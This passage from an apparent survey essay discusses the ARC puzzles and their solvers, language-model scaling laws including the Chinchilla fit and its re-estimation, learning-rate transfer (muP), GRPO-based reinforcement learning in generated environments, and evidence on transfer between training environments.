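Chollet had sketched a solution in 2019. Designers would write a small programming language whose basic operations, such as finding objects or reflecting a shape, expressed Core Knowledge. For each puzzle, a search algorithm would combine these operations into programs that reproduced the demonstrations, then run the three most promising programs on the test input. He thought creating such a language was critical to progress towards general AI, and that no existing machine-learning technique could make headway on ARC.

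Systems close to this plan have had some success. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program search without any neural network that solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the best neural network from the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. CompressARC looks for the most compact description of a single puzzle, an idea close to Solomonoff's. ARC Prize credits it with 20 to 34 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, with no earlier training. These results are impressive for so little data and computation, but general language models have scored far higher.

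Many of the best results still used programs, but language models wrote them. According to the news site The Decoder, Poetiq's system has a model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, and has the model fix any errors. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a similar method to score 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. On the games, Frieder's agents scored 75.56 per cent by trying short bursts of actions and keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. Reinforcement learning had adjusted some of the model's weights, but Frieder attributes the results to many design and training choices together.

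Nobody had to write the special language that Chollet thought essential. Halfway through the ARC-AGI-3 contest, ARC Prize reported that hand-crafted tools had made the agent from one leading team, Tufa Labs, perform worse. Astra used no code in either main harness and kept track of the games in its own shorthand, with entries such as "retract10 to2". When the foundation let it run code in a separate trial, it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict guards' movements.

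Chollet was right that it helps to propose explicit rules and check them against the examples, but he was wrong about the source of good proposals, which turned out to be large networks with broad training, much as Sutton would have predicted. There is little sign that his definition led OpenAI to this method, since the company had released o1, which also reasoned before answering, three months before the o3 result.

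### How much the models had practised

Chollet complained that developers can use practice to raise a model's skill, so it matters how much practice these models had. The rules allow training on ARC's public training puzzles, and OpenAI told the foundation that o3 had trained on about three quarters of them. In its review of the following year, ARC Prize (2025) found signs of ARC data in the training of a leading model. The model's reasoning used ARC's usual colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Secret puzzles prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still give it a lot of practice on puzzles of the same type.

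One way to estimate the value of outside data is to train a model without it. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on ARC's own puzzles, with the test answers hidden, for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network solved 44 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that the test remains unsolved as a measure of learning from little data. That seems right, since the models that score 98 per cent were trained on far more data.

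Inkling 2 Small solves over 80 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scores 2.6 per cent on the games. Some of that difference may be due to the harness, but a high score on the puzzles evidently does not guarantee the ability to explore an unfamiliar game.

Practice is a weaker explanation for Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, because the test was only a few months old and its scored games were secret. OpenAI may still have trained the model on the 25 public games or on many others like them, and ARC Prize's account of the results does not describe Astra's training. By Chollet's formula, any useful practice would count against Astra, either as prior knowledge (if the system under test is the trained model) or as experience (if it is the whole training process), while irrelevant text in its training would hardly count against it. ARC Prize counts only the actions taken after a game begins, so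 its results show that Astra learns these games efficiently with the knowledge it already has, but not how efficiently it acquired that knowledge.

### A useful target, but not proof of AGI

Someone who thinks AI can do without theory could fairly point out that no one has ever used Chollet's formula to score a system. ARC resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s, and a good puzzle designer might have produced something similar without any mathematics. The systems that solved ARC drew little on the approach he proposed.

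Still, the reasoning behind the formula led to a better test than most. In 2024 ARC exposed a weakness that many other benchmarks had missed, and ARC Prize says it "pinpointed" the arrival of reasoning models later that year. ARC also gave developers a target. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the 2026 contests. That year's prizes totaled nearly $1 million, very little by the standards of AI development. OpenAI cared enough about its low score to investigate the harness. The case fits Nguyen's view that the field needs good measures, though the test owes most to the informal argument about buying skill and very little to the algebra.

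ARC Prize does not treat a full score as proof of AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said so when it launched ARC-AGI-3 and again after Astra's result, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Chollet had suggested in 2019 that a machine with human-level ability at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called the idea highly speculative. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Replacing each test once AI systems pass it is a good way to find out what they still can't do, but it means that no ARC score can settle whether a system is generally intelligent.

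## Scaling language models by measured regularities

The developers of the large language models that did best on Chollet's puzzles relied on a simple training task and on measurements of how the error fell as networks grew. They had no exact account of intelligence to follow.

### Next-word prediction and the scaling hypothesis

Language models learn by predicting the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text. This one task can require different kinds of knowledge, since predicting what follows "The capital of Peru is" takes some geography and predicting what follows "347 + 285 =" takes arithmetic. Nobody has to label the data, because the text contains the right answers.

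In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a network with 175 billion parameters (weights), 117 times as many as its predecessor. Given a few examples in its input, it could do sums, translate or unscramble anagrams with no further training, though nobody had designed it to learn tasks this way.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay responding to GPT-3, describes a view that a few neural-network researchers had held for decades: intelligence is just simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on an enormous scale. It also suggests why scale might help. A network can begin by memorising the sums it sees, but the internet contains too many sums for that to keep working. With enough data and training, a general procedure for addition predicts better than a table of answers and takes up less room. This resembles Solomonoff's preference for short programs, though it is only an informal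 guess about what training finds. The essay's author had suspected that the gains were already fading and that going beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify, but GPT-3 was well past that size and the gains had continued.

The scaling hypothesis is close to a recipe for general intelligence, since it lists the ingredients and gives a reason to expect the result. But it doesn't give the amounts, so its supporters could blame any failure on a network that was still too small. Researchers could test the narrower claim that prediction error would keep falling at a steady rate.

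### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured that rate a few months before GPT-3 appeared. Their measure of error, the *loss*, is the average log-loss per token, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss closely followed

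L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, whether the network is small or large. A relation of this kind is a *power law*, and a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size, its data or the computation used is a *scaling law*. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and computation. The exponent for computation was only 0.050, so halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation.

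The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A network with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. People who had no theory could therefore get most of the benefit without finding the ideal design.

The laws also implied how to divide additional computation between network size and data. For a tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the network 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data. Developers built increasingly large networks and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters.

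*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this advice was wrong. Engineers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a training run, which improves the final result. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model, so runs measured partway through had not yet benefited, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Many of the Kaplan team's networks were also very small. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, matched the schedule to the length of each run, and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the computation.

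### One prediction, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite network.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on finite data.

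The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, since each token needs roughly two per parameter to make the prediction and four to calculate the gradient. A developer with a fixed computing budget can therefore calculate which values of N and D within that budget give the lowest predicted loss.

The team used the results to design Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, more than four times its data and about the same training budget. None of the models behind the formula had many more than 16 billion parameters, so applying it to these two is a real extrapolation:

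| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from finite size, 406.4/N^0.34 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from finite data, 410.7/D^0.28 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss, published constants | 1.993 | 1.937 |
| Predicted loss, re-estimated constants | 2.000 | 1.974 |

The formula adds a large penalty for Gopher's shortage of data and almost none for its size. As predicted, Chinchilla had a lower error than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of the test text may have been in Chinchilla's larger training set, but Chinchilla also did better on most exam questions and reasoning tasks.

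Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of them from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The published constants fitted these points badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical run. Their fitting program had also stopped too early. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

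The correction more than halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage, from 0.057 to 0.026. The published constants also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needed about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20. The corrected constants give about 20, in agreement with the team's two other methods. The practical advice still holds because it didn't depend on this one fit.

The two sets of constants differ more on how much improvement is left. By the published figures, Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the minimum, E, and by the new ones it is 0.16 above. E is language model developers' closest equivalent to Carnot's limit for steam engines, but they can only estimate it by extending a curve, and it applies to one kind of text. Researchers are still revising the curve. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas. On one large set of training runs,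 the combined formula's errors in extrapolating to bigger networks were about a third as large as those of Hoffmann's.

The mistake of 2020 wasted a lot of computation. The re-estimated formula implies that a network with 46 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would have matched Gopher's loss with half the computation. It would also have been about six times smaller, and so would have needed much less computation to run. A theory that predicted the exponents might have prevented the mistake, but none existed. Researchers corrected it two years later with better measurements.

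*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the corrected rule of 20 tokens per parameter is only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users also has to pay for running the model, so developers often train a small model on far more data than the rule recommends.

### What a lower loss does not reveal

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, but people care about particular abilities. A fall from 1.993 to 1.937 raises the typical probability given to the right token from 13.6 to 14.4 per cent, and the formula does not convert that into exam results. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0, but Chinchilla did worse in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. Someone who knew only the two losses could reasonably have expected a higher average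 score, but could not have predicted the size of the improvement or the exceptions.

A language model's loss also doesn't determine whether it will write offensive text. Hoffmann and colleagues had Chinchilla and Gopher each write 25,000 passages and scored them for insults, threats and other toxic language. The average score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference. A model trained to predict text can get better at predicting both offensive and inoffensive text.

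Researchers could use Kaplan's scaling laws to estimate roughly how low GPT-3's loss would be, but not to predict that it would learn new tasks from examples in its input. The laws gave companies good reason to expect that a larger model would be better at something, but they had to train and test the model to find out what.

### Learning rates that carry over from small networks to large ones

Developers did use theory to build these models, but it was about training. They can usually afford to train their largest network only once, so they must choose settings such as the learning rate in advance. With the usual setup, they cannot find the best learning rate for a small network and reuse it for the large one.

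Suppose a network has one input x, n hidden units and one output, (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ)x. Engineers usually start the weights u and v at random values, with each u of size about 1 and each v about 1/√n. Positive and negative products then partly cancel, so the sum has a size of about 1 however many units there are. One training step adds a multiple θ of each u to the matching v. This adds θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²)x to the output, and because squares can't cancel, the added part is about θnx. For the same θ, it is 100 times larger in a network with 10,000 units than in one with 100, so a step that suits the narrow network can be far too large for the wide one.

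The remedy is to start each v at about 1/n and make its learning rate n times smaller, so that the change in this part of the output is about θx at any width. Other layers need their own factors, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out in 2021 by studying networks as their width approaches infinity. They called the result the *maximal update parametrisation*, or μP. Simon and colleagues explain that if the factors neither stop learning nor make it explode, the features a very wide network detects either stay practically frozen during training or develop. μP lets them develop, which most tasks need.

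*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang, Hu and colleagues, turned this into a procedure: apply the factors, tune a small network, and copy its settings to the large one. In one image-recognition test, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten without μP as the width grew from 256 to 8,192, but stayed almost the same with it. The team then tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The resulting model beat the published scores for the original, and the tuning used only 7 per cent as much compute as the main training run. The team also tuned a model with 13 million parameters to find settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The method doesn't cover every setting, and it may not work if the small and large networks train on different data.

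Engineers could have achieved part of this through measurement alone, by finding the best learning rate at several small sizes and extending the curve. But *Tensor Programs V* found that wide networks with the usual settings did worse than μP networks even after their learning rate had been tuned, because other settings were wrong too. Somebody adjusting one number at a time could easily have missed that. This is strong evidence that mathematics can improve the training of large networks, and nothing in the mathematics refers to intelligence. However, the theory describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say it doesn't fully explain how well the method works at the widths people use.

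### The case for a scientific theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and learning-rate transfer is one of their main pieces of evidence. They also point to simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, to scaling laws, and to similarities between networks built in different ways. In one experiment, two image generators with quite different designs produced almost identical pictures from the same random noise. If design details matter so little, a fairly simple explanation may cover many systems.

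Their best example of a precise result concerns the curvature of the loss. In a valley shaped like a parabola with curvature s, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. If s is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots and lands higher up the opposite side. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. When researchers calculate each step from the whole dataset, the curvature in the steepest direction typically rises to about 2/η and hovers there without causing training to fail. Theorists have since explained that it stays there because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, but they can't yet fully explain why it rises in realistic networks.

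An important gap in the argument is that nobody can reliably calculate a scaling law's exponents in advance from the data and the design of the network. Hoffmann and colleagues took the form of their equation from statistics, and theoretical results for simpler cases suggested exponents of around ½, but the experiments gave 0.34 and 0.28. Simon and colleagues, who count Kepler among their precedents, might reply that his laws of planetary motion were also useful long before Newton explained them. The comparison is fair, but it means that scaling laws are so far evidence that there is something to explain.

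Simon and colleagues also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They think AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory alone, and they argue that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can follow. The second point is stronger. Genewein and colleagues list several major mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, so machines could well produce much of the theory. People would still need to understand the theory to check those machines with it.

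### How much came from computation and how much from algorithms

Estimates of how much computation better algorithms save vary widely:

- Genewein and colleagues cite gains of about 3 to 6 times a year, and multiply the lower figure by the growth in hardware and investment to get a rise in "effective compute" of about 10 times a year.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year.
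- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate from 231 language models that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which is about 2.7 times a year. The uncertainty runs from 1.8 to 6.3.
- *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Measured on a logarithmic scale, computation supplied 56 per cent of the combined growth if algorithms improved threefold a year, and 44 per cent if they improved sixfold. On these figures, computation and algorithms contributed about equally.

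Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a good reason to distrust any such division. They tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by removing improvements one at a time from a small network. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made the network 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced.

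The team found the missing gains when they varied the size of the experiment. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extrapolation, the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the largest compute budgets of 2017. Switching to Transformers and replacing Kaplan's advice with Hoffmann's together accounted for 88 per cent of the gains that the team could reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more as compute budgets grow. Part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may therefore come from using the same algorithm with more computation.

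This conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' view that most of the gains come from many small changes. Gundlach's experiments are more direct evidence, but their largest network had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for big models depend on extrapolating far beyond that size. Gundlach's conclusion does fit *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which attributes advances in the most capable models mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training computation. It finds that efficient algorithms matter more for reducing the computation needed to achieve existing abilities.

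The two largest algorithmic gains in Gundlach's account owe little to theory, and none of the large gains came from a definition of intelligence. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 and showed its value by testing it on translation. Hoffmann's advice came from 400 training runs, with some help from statistics in choosing the equation. Theory has contributed μP and some of the newer *optimisers*, the rules for adjusting the weights, but the choice of optimiser was worth less than a factor of two in Gundlach's tests. This pattern matches Nguyen's observation that successes in deep learning usually result from exploration rather than from confirming a prediction.

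### Where scaling stands in late 2026

Data could become the tightest limit. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a network with a trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion needs 216 trillion. If computation grows fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report* estimates for the largest models, data has to grow by √5, or about 2.2 times, a year. Datasets have grown about 2.5 times a year, which has been enough so far. But the amount of text people write doesn't grow that fast, and Hoffmann's team already trained Chinchilla on its Wikipedia text more than three times over. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this limit fairly smoothly by letting models generate data through interaction, in simulations or in the real world. That would change what the models learn from, and the constants Hoffmann's team measured on human text might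 no longer apply.

Much of the recent progress has come after *pretraining*, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Developers add reinforcement learning and let models use more computation while answering, as OpenAI did with o3. Neither gain appears in a formula that contains only the numbers of parameters and training tokens. People have measured other trends instead. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the difficulty of the tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Task difficulty is closer than the loss to what users care about, but this trend describes the past output of a whole industry and doesn't show how to design the next model.

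Forecasters have mostly been too cautious about what scaling would achieve. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1 per cent in June 2022 and 63.4 per cent a year later. Chinchilla had passed both figures by March 2022. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. The change shows how much the progress surprised people, but the new date may still be wrong.

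Supporters of scaling made mistakes too. *The Scaling Hypothesis* correctly predicted that the gains would continue well beyond GPT-3, but it recommended heading for trillions of parameters. Hoffmann's team showed in 2022 that developers were making their networks too large for their computing budgets. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also called it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Six years later, companies are racing to buy more computation because it is central to leadership in AI.

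## Training in reinforcement-learning environments

Text prediction trains a model on what people have already written. Reinforcement learning adds practice on tasks that a program can score. The idea of building environments for this purpose predates the language models now trained in them.

### Two early ideas about environments

In 2019 Clune thought that researchers were neglecting training environments. *AI-GAs* draws much the same lesson from the history of AI as Sutton did, that learned systems tend to replace hand-designed ones. Clune expected this to happen to network designs, learning algorithms and training environments, and considered environments the hardest of the three.

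POET, an algorithm from Clune's group, was a small demonstration. It started with a simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. Once the robot did well, POET copied the course, changed it slightly (a wider gap, say, or a taller stump) and trained a copy of the robot on the new version. It kept a new course only if it was neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots. POET also moved robots between courses, and a robot from another course often did better than one that had got stuck in a poor way of moving.

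POET could vary only a few features of the ground. Clune wanted a generator that could produce any environment, but such a generator needs a rule for choosing which ones to keep. He suggested keeping those in which agents from earlier environments learn faster than untrained agents do, but still have something to learn. He offered this as an idea for researchers to try and did not claim to have solved the problem.

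In 2020 the researcher Richard Ngo asked how many training environments would lead to general intelligence. On the "easy paths" hypothesis, many would do so readily. On the "hard paths" hypothesis, few would, and training in most environments would get stuck at narrow skills. Ngo took the second hypothesis seriously because people had once expected chess to require general intelligence, but chess programs turned out to be good only at chess. He also imagined giving other animals as many neurons as people have, without the added weight or energy use. He doubted that most species would then evolve the ability to do advanced mathematics, since solitary animals have little use for language and animals without flexible limbs have little use for tools.

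GPT-3, which appeared the same year, was evidence for easier paths, because it had gained a wide range of abilities from predicting ordinary text. Few researchers at the time were held back by a lack of environments, and those working on Go, for example, had not failed for lack of a good simulator. Ngo was concerned with the coming decades, though, and environments did become more important once language models were good enough to use them.

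### How a checked answer changes a model

A network with random weights would almost never produce a correct answer in words, because a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens allows about 10⁹² possible answers of 20 tokens. Developers therefore usually start reinforcement learning from a model that has already learned to predict text. Such a model gets some answers right, and training can make correct answers more common.

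The method works best on tasks that a program can check. The program might compare a final number with the known answer, run tests on a piece of code or pass a proof to a proof checker. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, set out a popular version called GRPO:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task. It chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
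2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's *advantage*.
4. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

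Suppose 2 of 8 attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The positive and negative advantages balance, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 apart from rounding.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
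|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a task 1 per cent of the time will fail all eight attempts 92 per cent of the time, so nearly all the computation spent on that task is wasted. At a success rate of 50 per cent, fewer than 1 group in 100 is wasted. Clune's preference for environments that are neither too hard nor too easy follows from this arithmetic.

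The method reinforces or discourages every token in an attempt equally, so a good step in a failed attempt becomes less likely and a pointless step in a successful one becomes more likely. Over many attempts these errors should largely cancel out, because good steps appear more often in successful attempts. GRPO also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model, and penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting version.

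In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with its R1 models. R1-Zero started from a network trained on text and practised on tasks such as mathematics and programming, with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 problems from AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek first trained R1 itself on some readable examples.

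### Building environments in bulk

Unlike school mathematics, office work and software maintenance do not come with plenty of problems and answers, so researchers have started generating training environments by the thousand. Each environment in *Envs-FORGE* (2026) consists of an instruction, a set of files, a reference solution, tests and an isolated computer system to run them in. A language model writes all five together. The training set includes only environments whose reference solution earns full reward. *AutoGym* (2026) starts from a blueprint that specifies the valid solutions and how to check them, then builds the environment and adds distractions.

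These checks matter because many generated environments are broken. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6 per cent of the tasks in unchecked, AI-written web environments could be completed within the allowed number of steps. An agent that fails an impossible task looks just like one that fails through its own mistakes. Small models learned poorly in the unchecked environments, better in verified ones, and best when they were also rewarded for partial progress.

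Collections of environments are growing quickly. *EnvSched* (2026) lists EnvFactory (85 environments and 953 tasks), EnvScaler (191 environments and about 7,000 scenarios) and Agent World Model (1,000 environments). *SPADE* (2026) describes Endless Terminals, which generated 3,255 tasks for an agent typing commands into a computer. Training on more of these tasks brought substantial gains, even with a simple algorithm and a reward based only on success or failure, and the gains carried over to a separate benchmark. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) replaces the real program with a language model that predicts how the environment would respond to each action. Its developers produced 4,000 simulated environments from a small pool of real examples.

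Other researchers concentrate on difficulty. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) makes existing tasks harder, partly by adding work that has to be done first. On one benchmark, this lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 86.67 to 28.57 per cent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 82.86 to 5.71 per cent. Models trained on records of the harder tasks did better than models trained on records of the originals in all nine comparisons, although this training used imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

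*EnvHarness* (2026) compares equal numbers of software-repair environments from three sources. Environments aimed at the limits of the agent's ability were the most useful. The agent's weights stayed fixed, and it learned by collecting short written lessons, 15 from 300 environments. The result therefore supports choosing tasks near the edge of an agent's ability for a reason other than the arithmetic of GRPO.

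Investors are also funding such work. Plato, a San Francisco start-up, builds simulated jobs for AI agents. Its backers include Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*.

### Mathematics as the best case

Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because problems are plentiful and a program can check whether a proof written in the computer language Lean is correct. Less than two years after R1's success with competition problems, AI systems were proving some of the field's most famous conjectures.

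The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, along with a version in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. The same month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered a proof that human experts had worked through.

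The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. It states that all the important zeros of a certain function have real part ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that the real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier version of the mathematics and then moving to one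 that seemed to let two ideas be combined. Alpöge says that Claude contributed a key idea towards the end.

These proofs show what the systems can do, but not which part of their training made it possible. Outsiders cannot directly inspect the training data behind the leading closed models, as Sharma and Chopra point out in *EsoLang-Bench* (2026). Practice on checkable problems very likely helped. But a model also benefits from training on a large body of mathematical writing and from working with an expert, and nobody has published a comparison that separates these effects.

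### Whether practice in one world helps in another

If practice improved only the skill practised, developers would need an environment for everything they wanted a model to do. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested this directly. They trained copies of a language model in one of five environments each, then tried every copy in all five. WebShop is an online shop, SearchQA consists of questions to answer with a search engine, TextCraft is about crafting items in Minecraft, ALFWorld is a household described in words, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. These are the scores, in per cent, for a model with 7 billion parameters:

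| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

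On average, training raised the score by 41 points in the training environment and by 3 points elsewhere. Fifteen of the 20 results in unfamiliar environments improved, but training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score by almost two thirds. Transfer between tasks in the same environment was much stronger. Training on only the easy WebShop tasks raised the score on the hard ones by 60 points. Training in several environments together gave consistently good results, which supports using large and varied collections of environments rather than a few polished ones.

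Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, looked for features of a training environment that help a model perform well in other environments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in four environments, one at a time. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box around a grid, prepared the model for a simulated science laboratory better than ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld's task of handling objects in a kitchen seems much more like laboratory work. Skills transferred better from environments that gave the model a lot of information to read at each step and whose tasks took long planning. Four environments are too few to establish a correlation, so the team also tried adding irrelevant details to what the model saw, without changing the task, and transfer consistently improved. If this holds for large models, a simulated office need not look much like a real one to teach general skills, though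 realism would still help with office work itself.

Studies of reasoning problems disagree more. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice at games improved a small model's algebra by 21.8 per cent, and practice at logic improved its results on a set of pattern-recognition tasks by 13.3 per cent. In *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025), however, practice on programming exercises cut a model's mathematics score by 13.8 per cent. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training helped with puzzles but hindered programming. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which calculates lower bounds on a trained model's accuracy that hold with high probability, finds that mathematics training helped with every other subject tested, including programming. Training improved on the untrained model in nine of the paper's twelve pairings of subjects.

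Differences in what the models had already read may explain some of the disagreement. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) finds that mathematics, programming and science, which are common in training text, benefit from practice in other subjects, while logic puzzles, simulations and tables, which are less common, hardly benefit. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), models that practised logic reached about 97 per cent on a logic test, while those that practised other subjects stayed at around 30 per cent. If this explanation is right, practice in other subjects mostly brings out abilities that a model already partly has. Difficulty also matters, and *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) warns that training only on very hard problems can make a model much worse at easier, related ones.

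Most of these experiments used models hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones, so they are stronger evidence that transfer can fail than that it must fail. They still count against a simple version of the easy-paths hypothesis, that practice at almost any demanding task makes a model better at everything.

### Programming in unfamiliar languages

Another way to test generality is to set familiar problems in an unfamiliar programming language. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, gave six language models easy programming tasks in Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Befunge, in which the program runs around a two-dimensional grid. The prompt explained the rules and included examples. The models averaged 12 per cent in Brainfuck and 29 per cent in Befunge. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with extensive reinforcement learning, did by far the best in Brainfuck, but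 could sort five items only 1 per cent of the time.

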